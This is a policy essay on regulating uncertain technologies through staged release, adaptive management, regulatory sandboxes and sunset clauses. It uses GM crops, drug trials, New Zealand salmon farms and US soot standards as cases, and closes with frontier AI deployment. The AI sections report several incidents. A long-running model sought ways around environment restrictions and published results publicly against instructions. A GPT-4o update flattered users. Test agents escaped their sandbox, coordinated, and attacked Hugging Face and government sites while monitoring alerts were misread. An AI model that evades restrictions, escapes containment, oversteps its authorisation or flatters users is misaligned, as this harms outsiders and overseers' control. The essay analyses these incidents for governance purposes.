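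Latour also used "collective experiment" for things that nobody had organised as experiments. His example was Europe's decision not to vaccinate livestock against foot-and-mouth disease, which he described as a test of how long unvaccinated herds could go without an outbreak. He asked whether this experiment was well or badly designed. To answer that, one needs to know which results would have allowed the policy to continue and which would have ended it.

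### Genetically modified crops

The European Union's Directive 2001/18 applies a step-by-step principle to the release of genetically modified organisms. Developers may relax containment and enlarge their releases only gradually, and only if an evaluation of the earlier steps indicates that the next one is acceptable for health and the environment.

A new maize might start in a sealed greenhouse, then move to a small isolated plot and to larger trials in several regions before going on sale. A national authority must consent to each field trial, and the developer must report the results. The authority can change, suspend or end a trial if new information about risks emerges. Selling the maize requires a separate consent and a plan for monitoring it. Once the maize is on sale, new evidence can justify a provisional national ban.

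The developer therefore has to produce results to progress. But the directive sets no general threshold, so officials still have to judge how much pollen drift or harm to insects is too much.

A field plot may also miss effects that depend on how many farmers grow the crop. In 1996, American farmers began planting soybeans that tolerated the weedkiller glyphosate. By 2000, scientists in Delaware had found a weed that had evolved resistance to it. Small trials would probably not have shown this, because resistance becomes likely when farmers spray large areas with the same chemical year after year.

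### The phases of drug trials

Drug developers follow a similar sequence, with clearer questions at each stage. The figures below are the US Food and Drug Administration's rough public estimates.

| Phase | People | Main question | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | What dose can people tolerate? | 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to help patients, and with what side effects? | 33% |
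| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Do the benefits hold up in a larger group? | 25–30% |
| 4 | Thousands, after approval | What harms appear in ordinary use? | – |

On these figures, only about 6 or 7 percent of the drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3 (0.7 × 0.33 × 0.25 to 0.3). The trials are therefore a real test, although companies also abandon drugs because they do not work or would not make money.

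Each stage has to last long enough for harm to appear. In March 2006, researchers at a London hospital gave six healthy men an antibody called TGN1412, at one five-hundredth of a dose that animals had tolerated. They treated the men about ten minutes apart, so they had little time to see how one reacted before treating the next. All six became critically ill. If the researchers had waited a day after treating the first man, they would probably have harmed only him.

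The process also continues after approval. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after it went on sale, when a trial found more heart attacks and strokes among people who had taken it for over 18 months. By then millions of people had used it, and withdrawing it could not reverse the harm already done.

### Adaptive management and the New Zealand salmon farms

In the 1970s the ecologists C. S. Holling and Carl Walters developed adaptive management for fisheries and other natural resources. Managers treat a decision as a test, monitor what happens and adjust the decision. The Australian judge Brian Preston, whom the Supreme Court of New Zealand quotes, denied that this is a "suck it and see" approach. Managers must set the goal in advance, and their monitoring must be good enough to give statistical confidence in the result.

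In *Sustain Our Sounds Incorporated v The New Zealand King Salmon Company Limited* (2014), the Supreme Court of New Zealand considered when adaptive management is cautious enough. The company wanted to put nine salmon farms in the Marlborough Sounds, a group of drowned valleys on the coast of the South Island. Fish farms add nitrogen to the water, and the board of inquiry that reviewed the plan said it would be an ecological disaster if this changed the trophic level of the Sounds (roughly, how rich the water is in nutrients). Most experts thought such a change unlikely, but they agreed that there was too little baseline information on water quality. Nobody had modelled the farms at their maximum feed levels.

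The board rejected five farms and approved four, with conditions. Sustain Our Sounds, the group that appealed, argued that the board could not approve any of them while it was unable to assess their effects. King Salmon replied that this amounted to demanding perfect or nearly perfect knowledge.

The conditions for the farm at Waitata show how the arrangement works:

| Stage | What moves the farm forward | What stops it or sends it back |
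|---|---|---|
| Before building | The council approves a baseline report, after review by an independent panel | Without approval, the company may not install any structures |
| First years of operation | The company may use up to 3,000 tonnes of feed a year | If the surroundings become too enriched, the company must cut the feed or, in serious cases, remove fish |
| Expansion | Three years at the current limit, no significant worsening since the previous year, compliance with all standards, and council approval | The same |

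At Waitata, the company could raise the limit by at most 1,000 tonnes at a time, up to 6,000, so it would need at least nine years to reach full production. The Richmond farm would start at 1,500 tonnes and grow by 500 at a time to 4,000, so it would need fifteen years.

The court began with a threshold question. Before a regulator can even consider adaptive management, there must be enough evidence for reasonable assurance that it will sufficiently reduce the uncertainty and manage the remaining risk. The regulator must then decide whether to prohibit the activity until more information is available. That depends on how grave the risk is, how important the activity is, how uncertain the effects are, and how far adaptive management would reduce the risk and the uncertainty. The court called the last of these vital, and accepted the board's four tests for judging it:

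1. There will be good baseline information about the environment.
2. The conditions provide for effective monitoring with appropriate indicators.
3. Thresholds trigger remedial action before the effects become overly damaging.
4. People can remedy the effects before they become irreversible.

King Salmon had difficulty with the first test because the baseline information did not exist yet. The court said that one would normally expect to have this information before starting. It accepted the arrangement because the company had to collect the information before putting anything in the water, and modelling suggested that the initial feed levels were safe. This seems reasonable, since granting a permit does not itself cause pollution. But it puts some pressure on the council, because stopping the project would mean disappointing a company that already had permission.

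The fourth test is convincingly met for the seabed near the farms, where the company can cut the feed or take fish out. It is harder to be confident about the Sounds as a whole, where the board itself thought the effects were more uncertain beyond 20 years. The board still granted consents for 35 years, because a 20-year term would have reduced the company's return by a quarter, and relied on the council to review the conditions if necessary.

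The court dismissed the appeal for three of the farms. In a separate judgment on the same day, it stopped the fourth to protect a natural landscape.

The court discussed an easier Canadian case about a winter road made of snow through a national park. Canada's Federal Court of Appeal thought that any harm would probably be limited, partly because the project was highly reversible. It also said that adaptive management counters the "potentially paralysing effects" of the precautionary principle, which is Sunstein's worry. That reasoning works for a snow road, but a court could not apply it to a project whose effects would remain after the project ended.

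### Why most adaptive management plans failed

The American legal scholar Holly Doremus argued in 2007 that precaution in managing natural resources should be combined with "learning while doing". Officials would act on incomplete evidence but treat the decision as provisional and keep gathering information. This answers the complaint that precaution preserves ignorance, provided that officials actually learn.

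Plans for adaptive management often don't lead to experiments. In 1997 Carl Walters reviewed 25 attempts to plan adaptive management for rivers and coasts, in which he had taken part himself. Only seven led to large-scale experiments, and he considered only two of those well designed, with controls and replication. Most of the others disappeared or got stuck in endless refinement of computer models. Ten years later he reported that people had tried adaptive management in more than 100 fisheries cases, and that most of them never led to an experiment.

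Walters blamed institutions more than science. Agencies lacked money for the extra monitoring, decision-makers were unwilling to admit uncertainty, and few people would do the hard work of running a complicated programme. Some researchers and managers also saw experiments as a threat to their existing work. Monitoring was a serious problem even where managers started an experiment.

These figures measure whether anyone ran a proper experiment, not how much environmental damage followed. If a plan fails before a fish farm opens, the only consequence may be that the farm is never built. The danger is that an agency approves the farm on a promise of monitoring and then runs out of money. King Salmon's conditions partly guard against this, because the company cannot expand without an approved annual report. But if monitoring became lax, the company could keep producing at its existing level unless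 the council enforced the conditions.

In 2011, Doremus recommended that agencies analyse the prospects for learning before they choose adaptive management, and have outside experts check the analysis. This would rule out some projects at the start. It would also identify cases where learning would be valuable but looks too expensive, so that a government could decide whether to pay for it.

### Regulatory sandboxes

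A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial of a product with real users, limited in time and scale, sometimes with rules relaxed. A trial usually lasts about six months. An early version was Project Catalyst, which the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau launched in 2012 to encourage consumer-friendly financial products. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority made the name popular when it opened a sandbox in 2016. By 2020 the World Bank had counted 73 sandboxes for financial technology in 57 countries.

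The limits on time and scale cap the losses from a mistake. Suppose that a flaw in a new payment app would cost each customer £200. If the company launched the app to a million people, customers could lose £200 million in total. If it tested the app on 1,000 people, they could lose at most £200,000, which the regulator could require the company to set aside for refunds. At the end of the trial, the regulator can approve the app for general sale, ask for changes or refuse. It can also end the trial early if customers are losing money.

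A sandbox can teach the regulator about its own rules as well as about the product, but this happens less often than it could. *Towards an Experimental Governance Framework for Emerging Technologies* (de Andrade, Anttila and colleagues, 2023) found that sandboxes focus too much on whether products comply with existing law. It also found signs of change, citing Colombia's use of a sandbox to inform future policy. The report comes partly from Open Loop, a programme backed by the technology company Meta, which has an interest in more flexible rules. The criticism is still plausible, because a company usually enters a sandbox to find out how to get its product approved.

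Kaivanto, who used signal detection theory to compare the losses from false alarms and missed hazards, argues that sandboxes work because they keep the possible losses small enough for the regulator to wait and monitor. They therefore suit specific applications but not general-purpose AI models. In 2024, for example, Britain's medicines regulator opened AI Airlock, a sandbox for AI medical devices. The regulator can check whether a program that reads scans misses tumours, and estimate the harm from each missed tumour. Nobody can make a similar estimate for a general-purpose model without knowing what people will use it for.

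Limiting the number of users does less to limit the harm from a powerful general-purpose AI model than from a payment app. A thousand people testing the app can lose only the money they put into it, but one person with the model might use it to harm many people outside the trial. A regulator could still test particular uses of the model in a sandbox, but approving those uses would provide little evidence about others.

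### Early effects, representative stages and a way back

These arrangements work only if harm appears before the technology has moved far beyond the stage that caused it. Suppose a company starts with 100 users and multiplies that number by ten each year, and its product makes people ill after three years. By the time the first users fall ill, there will be 100,000. If each stage had lasted four years, there would still be only 100. A regulator who does not know the delay cannot be sure how long each stage should be, and no company will wait thirty years between stages.

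Staged release also works only if small stages resemble large ones. A bay might absorb the waste from up to 5,500 tonnes of salmon feed a year but change suddenly beyond that. A farm that increased its feed by 1,000 tonnes at a time would cause no trouble at 3,000, 4,000 or 5,000 tonnes and then cross the limit at 6,000, so its good record would have been misleading. Monitoring helps if it tracks something that worsens gradually before the sudden change, which is why the New Zealand board wanted an index of nutrient enrichment that could trigger a response.

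Finally, it must be possible to reverse the development. Environment Guide's *Information Principles and Adaptive Management* includes, among New Zealand's criteria for staged development, a real ability to remove some or all of the development if monitoring results warrant it. Removing a salmon farm is fairly easy, but that would not necessarily restore the water. Some lakes stay murky for decades after pollution stops, because phosphorus keeps leaking out of the mud at the bottom.

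A payment app can meet all of these conditions. Most losses show up quickly in customers' accounts, a thousand customers can be fairly typical of a million, and the company can refund the losses. An organism designed to spread through a wild population fails the last condition as soon as anyone releases it, even on a small plot, so a regulator could turn back only while the organism is still in a sealed laboratory.

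## Sunset clauses and regulation planned for revision

Regulators who know little about a technology also know little about whether their rules for it are too strict or too lax, so they can plan to revise the rules. A planned adaptive regulation provides in advance for gathering evidence about its effects and for its own revision. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, described the idea as combining a commitment to reconsider the policy from scratch with a systematic effort to find new facts in time to use them.

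Suppose a government bans delivery drones from flying above 120 metres. It could promise to reconsider the limit in four years, and meanwhile pay for a record of near misses with aircraft at different heights. Officials might never use the record if they had not promised a review, and without the record they would repeat the original argument with the same facts.

Other ways of changing a rule may lack one of these parts, and they differ in what happens if nobody acts:

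| Arrangement | Must someone gather evidence? | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amendment | No | The rule continues |
| Review clause | Not always | The rule continues |
| Sunset clause | Not always | The rule expires on a set date |
| Experimental legislation | Yes | The rule usually expires |
| Planned adaptive regulation | Yes | Depends on the rule |

Lawmakers use experimental legislation, which is temporary and often limited to one place or group, to find out whether a rule should apply more widely. A city might let electric scooters use its cycle lanes for a year. If injuries fell, the cause might be the new rule or a mild winter. Comparing the city with a similar one that kept its old rule would help distinguish the two. Ranchordás (2021), in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes*, argues that poor design often limits what such experiments can show.

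### Five programmes out of thirty-two

McCray and colleagues looked for American programmes that already worked this way, mostly in health, safety and the environment. They started from a report to the American Bar Association, asked lawyers and officials for more examples, and found 32 initiatives. Five met their definition: reviews of national air quality standards, investigation of aircraft accidents, monitoring of drugs after approval, nutrition standards for people, and nutrition standards for animals.

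McCray and colleagues excluded more than half of the 32 cases because they could not confirm that anyone had carried them out, or because the cases involved no substantive change to a rule. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. In other cases, agencies changed rules without gathering evidence, or gathered evidence but left the rules as they were. The federal road safety agency published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which anyone had used the studies to adjust a rule.

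In all five successful programmes, the people who assess the evidence are separate from the people who decide what to do about it. The NTSB, for example, investigates air accidents but does not license aircraft. It belonged to the Department of Transportation until 1975. Congress made it independent after cargo doors failed on some DC-10 airliners and critics accused the manufacturer, the aviation regulator and the White House of resisting the board's recommendations.

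The pressure for these arrangements came from outside the agencies. McCray and colleagues suggest several reasons why regulators dislike them. Companies may resent obeying a rule that might soon be relaxed, and may prefer a poor rule that stays the same to a better one that keeps changing. An agency that changes its mind can also look weak, and reviews use money that the agency needs for new rules.

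Planned reviews are attractive mainly because they create demand for research. Once a decision looks permanent, few people will pay for studies that might show it was mistaken. But the survey cannot show how much these programmes improved safety, because it did not compare their results with those of ordinary rules. Its search was also informal, so five out of 32 is not an estimate of how common such programmes are.

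### The American limit on soot

McCray and colleagues considered the air quality programme the most fully developed of the five. In 1977 Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its air quality standards by the end of 1980 and every five years after that. One standard covers particulate matter (soot, dust and other small particles that people breathe in).

The Congressional Research Service's *Ozone and Particulate Matter Air Standards* and the D.C. Circuit's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. EPA* (2026), a federal appeals court ruling, describe the main steps:

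1. EPA staff plan the review and summarise the new research.
2. A committee of outside scientists reviews the existing standard and recommends any changes.
3. EPA's Administrator, a presidential appointee, makes the decision and must explain any important departure from the committee's advice.

Congress also gave EPA more money for particulate research than the agency had requested, and the National Academy of Sciences helped direct a ten-year programme towards questions EPA would have to answer in its coming reviews. The reviews changed which particles EPA regulated as well as the amount it allowed. The agency was at first concerned about visible smoke, but when studies linked illness more strongly to smaller particles, it set limits for those under 10 micrometres across, and later for those under 2.5.

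This learning was valuable but slow. EPA's *Review of the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Particulate Matter* (2020) includes a history of the earlier reviews. In the table, each deadline after the first is counted as five years after the previous decision. The annual limits are for particles under 2.5 micrometres and are given in micrograms per cubic metre of air.

| Decision | Due | Result |
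|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 1980 | Limits for particles under 10 micrometres |
| 1997 | 1992 | First limits for particles under 2.5 micrometres, including an annual limit of 15 |
| 2006 | 2002 | Annual limit kept at 15, daily limit tightened |
| 2012 | 2011 | Annual limit cut to 12 |
| 2020 | 2017 | Annual limit kept at 12 |
| 2024 | 2025 | Annual limit cut to 9 |

The first five decisions were about four years late on average. According to the Congressional Research Service, EPA estimated that compliance with the 2006 revision would prevent between 1,200 and 13,000 premature deaths a year. If the agency could have reached the same decision on time, the four-year delay led to roughly 5,000 to 50,000 premature deaths. McCray and colleagues reply that five years may be too short for the science to develop and for a careful review. If so, Congress should set a longer interval that EPA can meet.

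Lawsuits have often been necessary to make EPA finish its reviews of air quality standards. Legal Planet's *The Long, Slow Path to Improved Air Quality Standards* (2013) reports that several states and the American Lung Association sued in 2012 over a missed deadline, and EPA tightened the annual limit that December. But this works only when someone wants a review. Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026), a law firm's article, reports that reviews of the standards for the other five pollutants were all overdue by April 2026. EPA had last reviewed carbon monoxide in 2011. Nobody was suing, because environmental groups expected the current administration to make decisions they would dislike.

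The reduction from 12 to 9 shows how hard it is to separate evidence from politics. In 2020 the scientific committee could not agree whether to lower the limit, and the Administrator kept it. After a change of president, a new Administrator dismissed the committee, appointed another and reopened the question. EPA added recent studies to its scientific summary, and the new committee agreed unanimously that 12 was too high. A majority recommended between 8 and 10. The newer evidence may well justify the lower limit, but Administrators have some control over the committee's advice because they can replace its members.

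After another change of president, EPA asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down the agency's own rule. The court refused in June 2026, so EPA would have to go through the normal process to replace the limit. Harvard EELP's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* explains that the court also allowed EPA to revise standards early without the thorough review that the five-year schedule requires. This helps the agency respond to new science but also makes it easier for each administration to reopen the last one's decision.

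Industry groups asked the Supreme Court in August to review the ruling (Chemnick, 2026, *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards*). EPA has missed its deadline for deciding which areas meet the new limit. The agency is appealing a court order to make those decisions by early February (Lotshaw, 2026, *EPA Appeals Order To Determine Soot Standard Compliance*).

### How a sunset clause shifts the burden

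The old soot limits stayed in force while EPA was late. With a five-year sunset clause, the 1997 limits would have expired in 2002, leaving the country with no limits on these particles until 2006 unless somebody had extended them.

Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, explains that temporary and permanent laws formally differ only in what happens if the legislature does nothing. A permanent law stays in force unless its opponents get it repealed, whereas a temporary law expires unless its supporters get it renewed. This matters because blocking a bill is much easier than passing one.

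Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that a law's supporters have enough votes to pass it again, a 15 percent chance that its opponents have enough to repeal it, and a 60 percent chance that neither side does. A permanent law then has an 85 percent chance of surviving, compared with 25 percent for an expiring one. The ten-year American ban on certain assault weapons, adopted in 1994, lapsed this way in 2004 despite proposals to make it permanent.

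Gersen favours temporary laws for newly recognised risks because lawmakers' first judgements about them are likely to be wrong. An expiry date gives lawmakers a chance to use what they have learned since. He traces the argument to Alexander Hamilton, who defended the two-year limit on army funding in the US Constitution because it would force Congress to reconsider the need for an army and vote on it in public.

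One objection is that people cannot plan around rules that may disappear. Ranchordás (2015), in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations*, replies that laws may need some temporary uncertainty to keep up with society, and that this can give people enough certainty in the long run. Her reply is stronger for a rule about a changing technology than for one that requires a company to build a factory that will last forty years.

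### Routine renewal, repeated lobbying and slow harms

After the first state sunset law in 1976, half the American states adopted some version, usually requiring legislators to review agencies or regulations periodically and end those no longer needed. Gersen reports that the laws soon fell out of favour because the reviews took a lot of work and seemed to achieve little. He cites the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who thought that legislatures had abolished only trivial regulations, which they would probably have repealed anyway.

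A later analysis is more favourable to sunset laws but reaches the same conclusion about routine renewal. Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises a study of state laws that he wrote with T. Jones. They found the most consistent gains where the laws applied to whole agencies. But Quandt writes that a sunset date becomes merely symbolic if nobody believes the rule will expire.

Expiry dates also invite repeated lobbying. Since the late 1970s, Congress has periodically extended a group of temporary tax provisions. Gersen notes that legislators may gain more from a series of short deals with interest groups than from one long deal. A company that makes a restricted chemical can lobby against the restriction at every renewal, while the people it protects may not know that a vote is coming.

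Kysar (2011) denies that sunset clauses tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Fagan and Faure (2012), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, reply that her argument is convincing for taxes but that she applies it too broadly. They seem right that the effect depends on what is being regulated. Setting a date for expiry or revision brings new information only if somebody is gathering it. The government was doing so for soot, but nobody was for nano-sunscreens.

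The expiry date may also come before a slow harm has had time to appear. A legislature could instead tie expiry to an event, such as the completion of a specified study. *A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses* (2025) discusses such clauses, which resemble the European Commission's practice of tying provisional measures to the state of knowledge. These clauses keep a regulation from expiring too early, but the regulation can last indefinitely if nobody completes the study.

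### Accelerated approval of drugs

Permissions can be provisional too. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has given accelerated approval to some drugs for serious illnesses, based on an early sign that they probably work. A cancer drug might qualify because it shrinks tumours, before anybody knows whether patients live longer. The company must then usually run a confirmatory trial to find out.

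Many of these trials have been late. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department found that 104 of 278 applications with accelerated approval still had unfinished trials. For 35 of those, at least one trial was past its original completion date, in a few cases by more than five years. The company has little reason to hurry, because it can sell the drug before the trial is finished and a bad result might end the sales.

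The results have also often been disappointing. In a 2024 paper in the medical journal *JAMA*, Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of them. The FDA had nevertheless given regular approval to 29, at least nine of them on other evidence, such as slower tumour growth. Companies or the FDA had withdrawn ten, and seven were still pending.

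Some failures should be expected because the programme is meant to give dying patients a drug before anyone can be sure it works. And a trial that fails to show a benefit does not prove there is none. The stronger criticism is that the FDA was slow to act on bad results. In 2011 it approved Makena, an injection intended to prevent premature birth. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019, and the agency's drug centre proposed withdrawal in 2020. The manufacturer contested this, and the drug stayed on sale until 2023.

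In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA more power over these trials. The agency may now require a company to have its trial under way before approval, and it must set conditions for the trial, possibly including a target completion date. Companies must report their progress about every six months, and the FDA can use a quicker procedure to withdraw a drug. These changes should reduce delays, but approval still does not expire if a trial is late.

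Oye (2016), in *Lessons of the Past*, describes adaptive licensing, a proposal that would also approve drugs earlier and conditionally. At first, doctors could give a drug only to the patients with the best balance of benefit and risk. Registries and electronic health records would track those patients, and regulators would adjust the licence as results arrived. Ordinary treatment would supply some of the evidence, but without a comparison group it could be hard to tell whether the drug had helped.

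### Expiring restrictions and expiring permissions

Accelerated approval is meant to be provisional, but it lasts until the FDA acts to end it. In the European Union, a drug's conditional approval lasts one year, and the company must apply to renew it. Under that rule, Makena's manufacturer would have needed a renewal after the failed trial, and a delay would have hurt the manufacturer instead of the patients taking the drug. But patients could also lose a good drug because its trial finished late.

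A sunset clause generally favours introducing a technology if it ends a restriction, and restraint if it ends a permission. Suppose that a new pesticide faces the same voting odds as before. A temporary ban would have a 75 percent chance of lapsing, which would leave farmers free to spray. If the pesticide is illegal without a licence, a temporary licence would have the same chance of lapsing, and farmers would then have to stop. The legislature may know equally little about the pesticide in both cases, so it chooses between experimentation and precaution when it decides whether to pass a temporary ban or a temporary licence.

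A temporary restriction makes most sense where harm would appear quickly and end when people stopped using the technology. Where harm might be slow or irreversible, a temporary permission is safer, but legislators must be willing to let it expire despite pressure from people who have come to depend on the technology. If they require only evidence that no one has fallen ill yet, they will keep renewing permission for a product whose harm takes decades to appear.

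## Frontier AI released in steps to learn from use

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" facing governments that want to regulate these models. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may entrench ineffective rules, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

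Some developers think they can escape the dilemma by releasing AI in steps, so that evidence arrives while the stakes are still fairly low.

### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI has also held a model back. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. It published only a small version at first because it feared people would use the full model to produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions over the next nine months, ending with the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

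OpenAI now thinks it treated GPT-2 with more caution than the model's abilities called for. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, makes the case for what the company calls iterative deployment. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can predict from theory and laboratory tests everything that will go wrong with an AI system.
2. AI improves gradually rather than in one sudden leap, so each system resembles the next.
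3. Developers can therefore learn from the use of today's system how to make the next one safe.
4. Gradual releases also give society time to adapt.
5. Releasing AI systems therefore helps to make AI safe.

The first step is van de Poel's, and plenty of evidence supports it. The second is less certain, because AI can improve gradually on average and still change abruptly in the respect that matters. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a change. Earlier models gave up and returned to the user when they met a restriction in their working environment. A new model, built to work by itself for very long periods, often kept looking for a way around the restriction, so experience with the earlier models would have been a poor guide to its behavior.

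OpenAI discovered the problem by letting its own staff use the model under monitoring. It paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. It then restored limited access. This is close to what van de Poel asks of a responsible experiment, but the model had already published a result on a public website after being told to share it only inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but at least six later record entries in a public programming contest built on it. The leak seems to have been harmless, but OpenAI could not have undone it if it had been dangerous.

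Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's policy research, objected that the 2025 statement subtly favours releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI says it may limit a risky model to trusted users or release only tools made with it. But the company would decide for itself when a risk was serious enough to justify these limits, so it would control both the burden and the standard of proof.

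### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, also want society to learn from use, but they rely less on AI companies to manage the process. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. After developers build a better model, other companies must turn it into products, and people must then change how they work. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

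They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly road testing could expand. Medicine shows why such caution is necessary. The software company Epic sold hospitals a program to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The program relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it worked best when a doctor had already noticed the problem.

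Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that precaution is poorly suited to AI, because people cannot identify most of its risks before they use it. Like Wildavsky, they prefer resilience. They want governments to require reports of failures, protect whistleblowers, build early warning systems and strengthen defences against attack. Many of these measures would be useful whether or not AI turned out to be dangerous.

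Slow adoption offers little protection against criminals, who can use a new model without first reorganising a company. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, and argue instead that defenders can use the same tools as attackers. For example, programs that automatically find software flaws have been freely available for years and have become important for defence. But they concede that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk, and that American governments have done little to prepare them. A government that follows their advice has to build these defences as AI spreads, and may not finish in time.

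### The flattering update to GPT-4o

One episode went much as supporters of iterative deployment would hope. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. Users posted replies in which it praised absurd business plans and applauded a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI adjusted the model's instructions on the night of 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

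OpenAI said on 2 May that the update had done well in automated tests and that the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and trusted the favourable results. It had also trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward agreeable answers. The company promised to test for sycophancy and to treat such problems as a reason to block a release.

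OpenAI could reverse the update quickly because the model ran on its own computers. If it had published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, it could not have recalled the copies. Nobody can withdraw GPT-2, for example, because OpenAI published its weights.

The episode is less reassuring about harms that users enjoy. A small trial missed the flattery because people liked it, and OpenAI noticed only when the replies became ridiculous enough for users to complain in public. Milder flattery could continue for much longer. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) mentions separate lawsuits in which at least eight states claim that ChatGPT pretends to be compassionate, encourages paranoia and gives dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built in protections for children and will keep improving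 the model. If the states are right, the rollback removed only the most obvious part of the problem.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within about a day OpenAI agreed to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, when it said only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day, though that was probably hundreds of thousands of people.

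The protest is evidence that some users depended on the older model, but it does not show how many, and others preferred that model for their work. OpenAI gave way even though it was offering a newer model as a replacement. A regulator who ordered a popular model withdrawn for safety reasons would probably face stronger resistance, especially if there was no replacement.

### Tests that reached real organisations

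Van de Poel asks experimenters to exhaust other reasonable ways of learning about a technology before they expose the public to it. AI companies do much of this learning through tests before release, and in 2026 some of these tests affected outsiders.

In July OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. The models worked as agents, taking long series of actions by themselves. They escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, investigated at OpenAI's request and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

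The table combines Forlini's account with allegations from a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed on 16 November. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports the allegations.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, which OpenAI takes to be part of the test (alleged) |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes testing after an outage and repairs (alleged) |
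| 9 July | Agents regain access to the internet (alleged) |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its peak |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether its own data is affected |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |

OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". On 20 July it also published an account of how limited use had helped it make long-running models safer. In it, OpenAI reported no serious evasion of safeguards since restoring access. That statement was about models its staff were using, whereas the models in the cyberattack tests ran with fewer safeguards.

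The flattering update affected people who knew they were using ChatGPT and could complain, whereas Hugging Face did not know it was part of an experiment and had to discover the attack itself. According to the lawsuit, its security team spent two weeks repairing the damage. Supporters of resilience can fairly point out that Hugging Face detected the attack and recovered, though a hospital might have had more trouble.

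On 30 July Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. OpenAI's agents also reached Australian government websites, including a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports California's claim that OpenAI models accessed non-public data from Australian government sites in June.

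The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Infobae, it alleges that the company had made only 27 of these cases public. The figure of 80 comes from OpenAI's own reports and does not mean 80 successful attacks. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. That may be a good defence, but it also suggests that the problem is widespread. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

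These incidents count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI's risks arise mainly from deployment rather than development. They also show a limit of rules that apply only when a company releases a model. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release, so a regulator who checked models just before release would not have examined it.

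### Frontier AI and the conditions for a responsible experiment

Measured against van de Poel's conditions, companies do better with released chatbots than with the tests that went wrong in 2026.

| Condition | Released chatbots | The 2026 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Quick to reveal obvious faults, poor for harms that users like or do not notice | OpenAI missed or misread early warnings |
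| Stopping | OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update within days | OpenAI identified its agents only after the victim had disclosed the attack |
| Containment | Possible while the company hosts the model, but not after it publishes the weights | Failed |
| Gradual scaling | Each model may be only a little more capable, but can reach most users almost at once | Hundreds of agents acted together |
| Avoiding lock-in | Some users already resist withdrawal | Little public dependence on unreleased models |
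| Democratic approval | No elected body approved the GPT-4o update | No elected body approved the July tests |
| Right to withdraw | Users can leave, though others may still be affected | Outsiders did not know they were involved |

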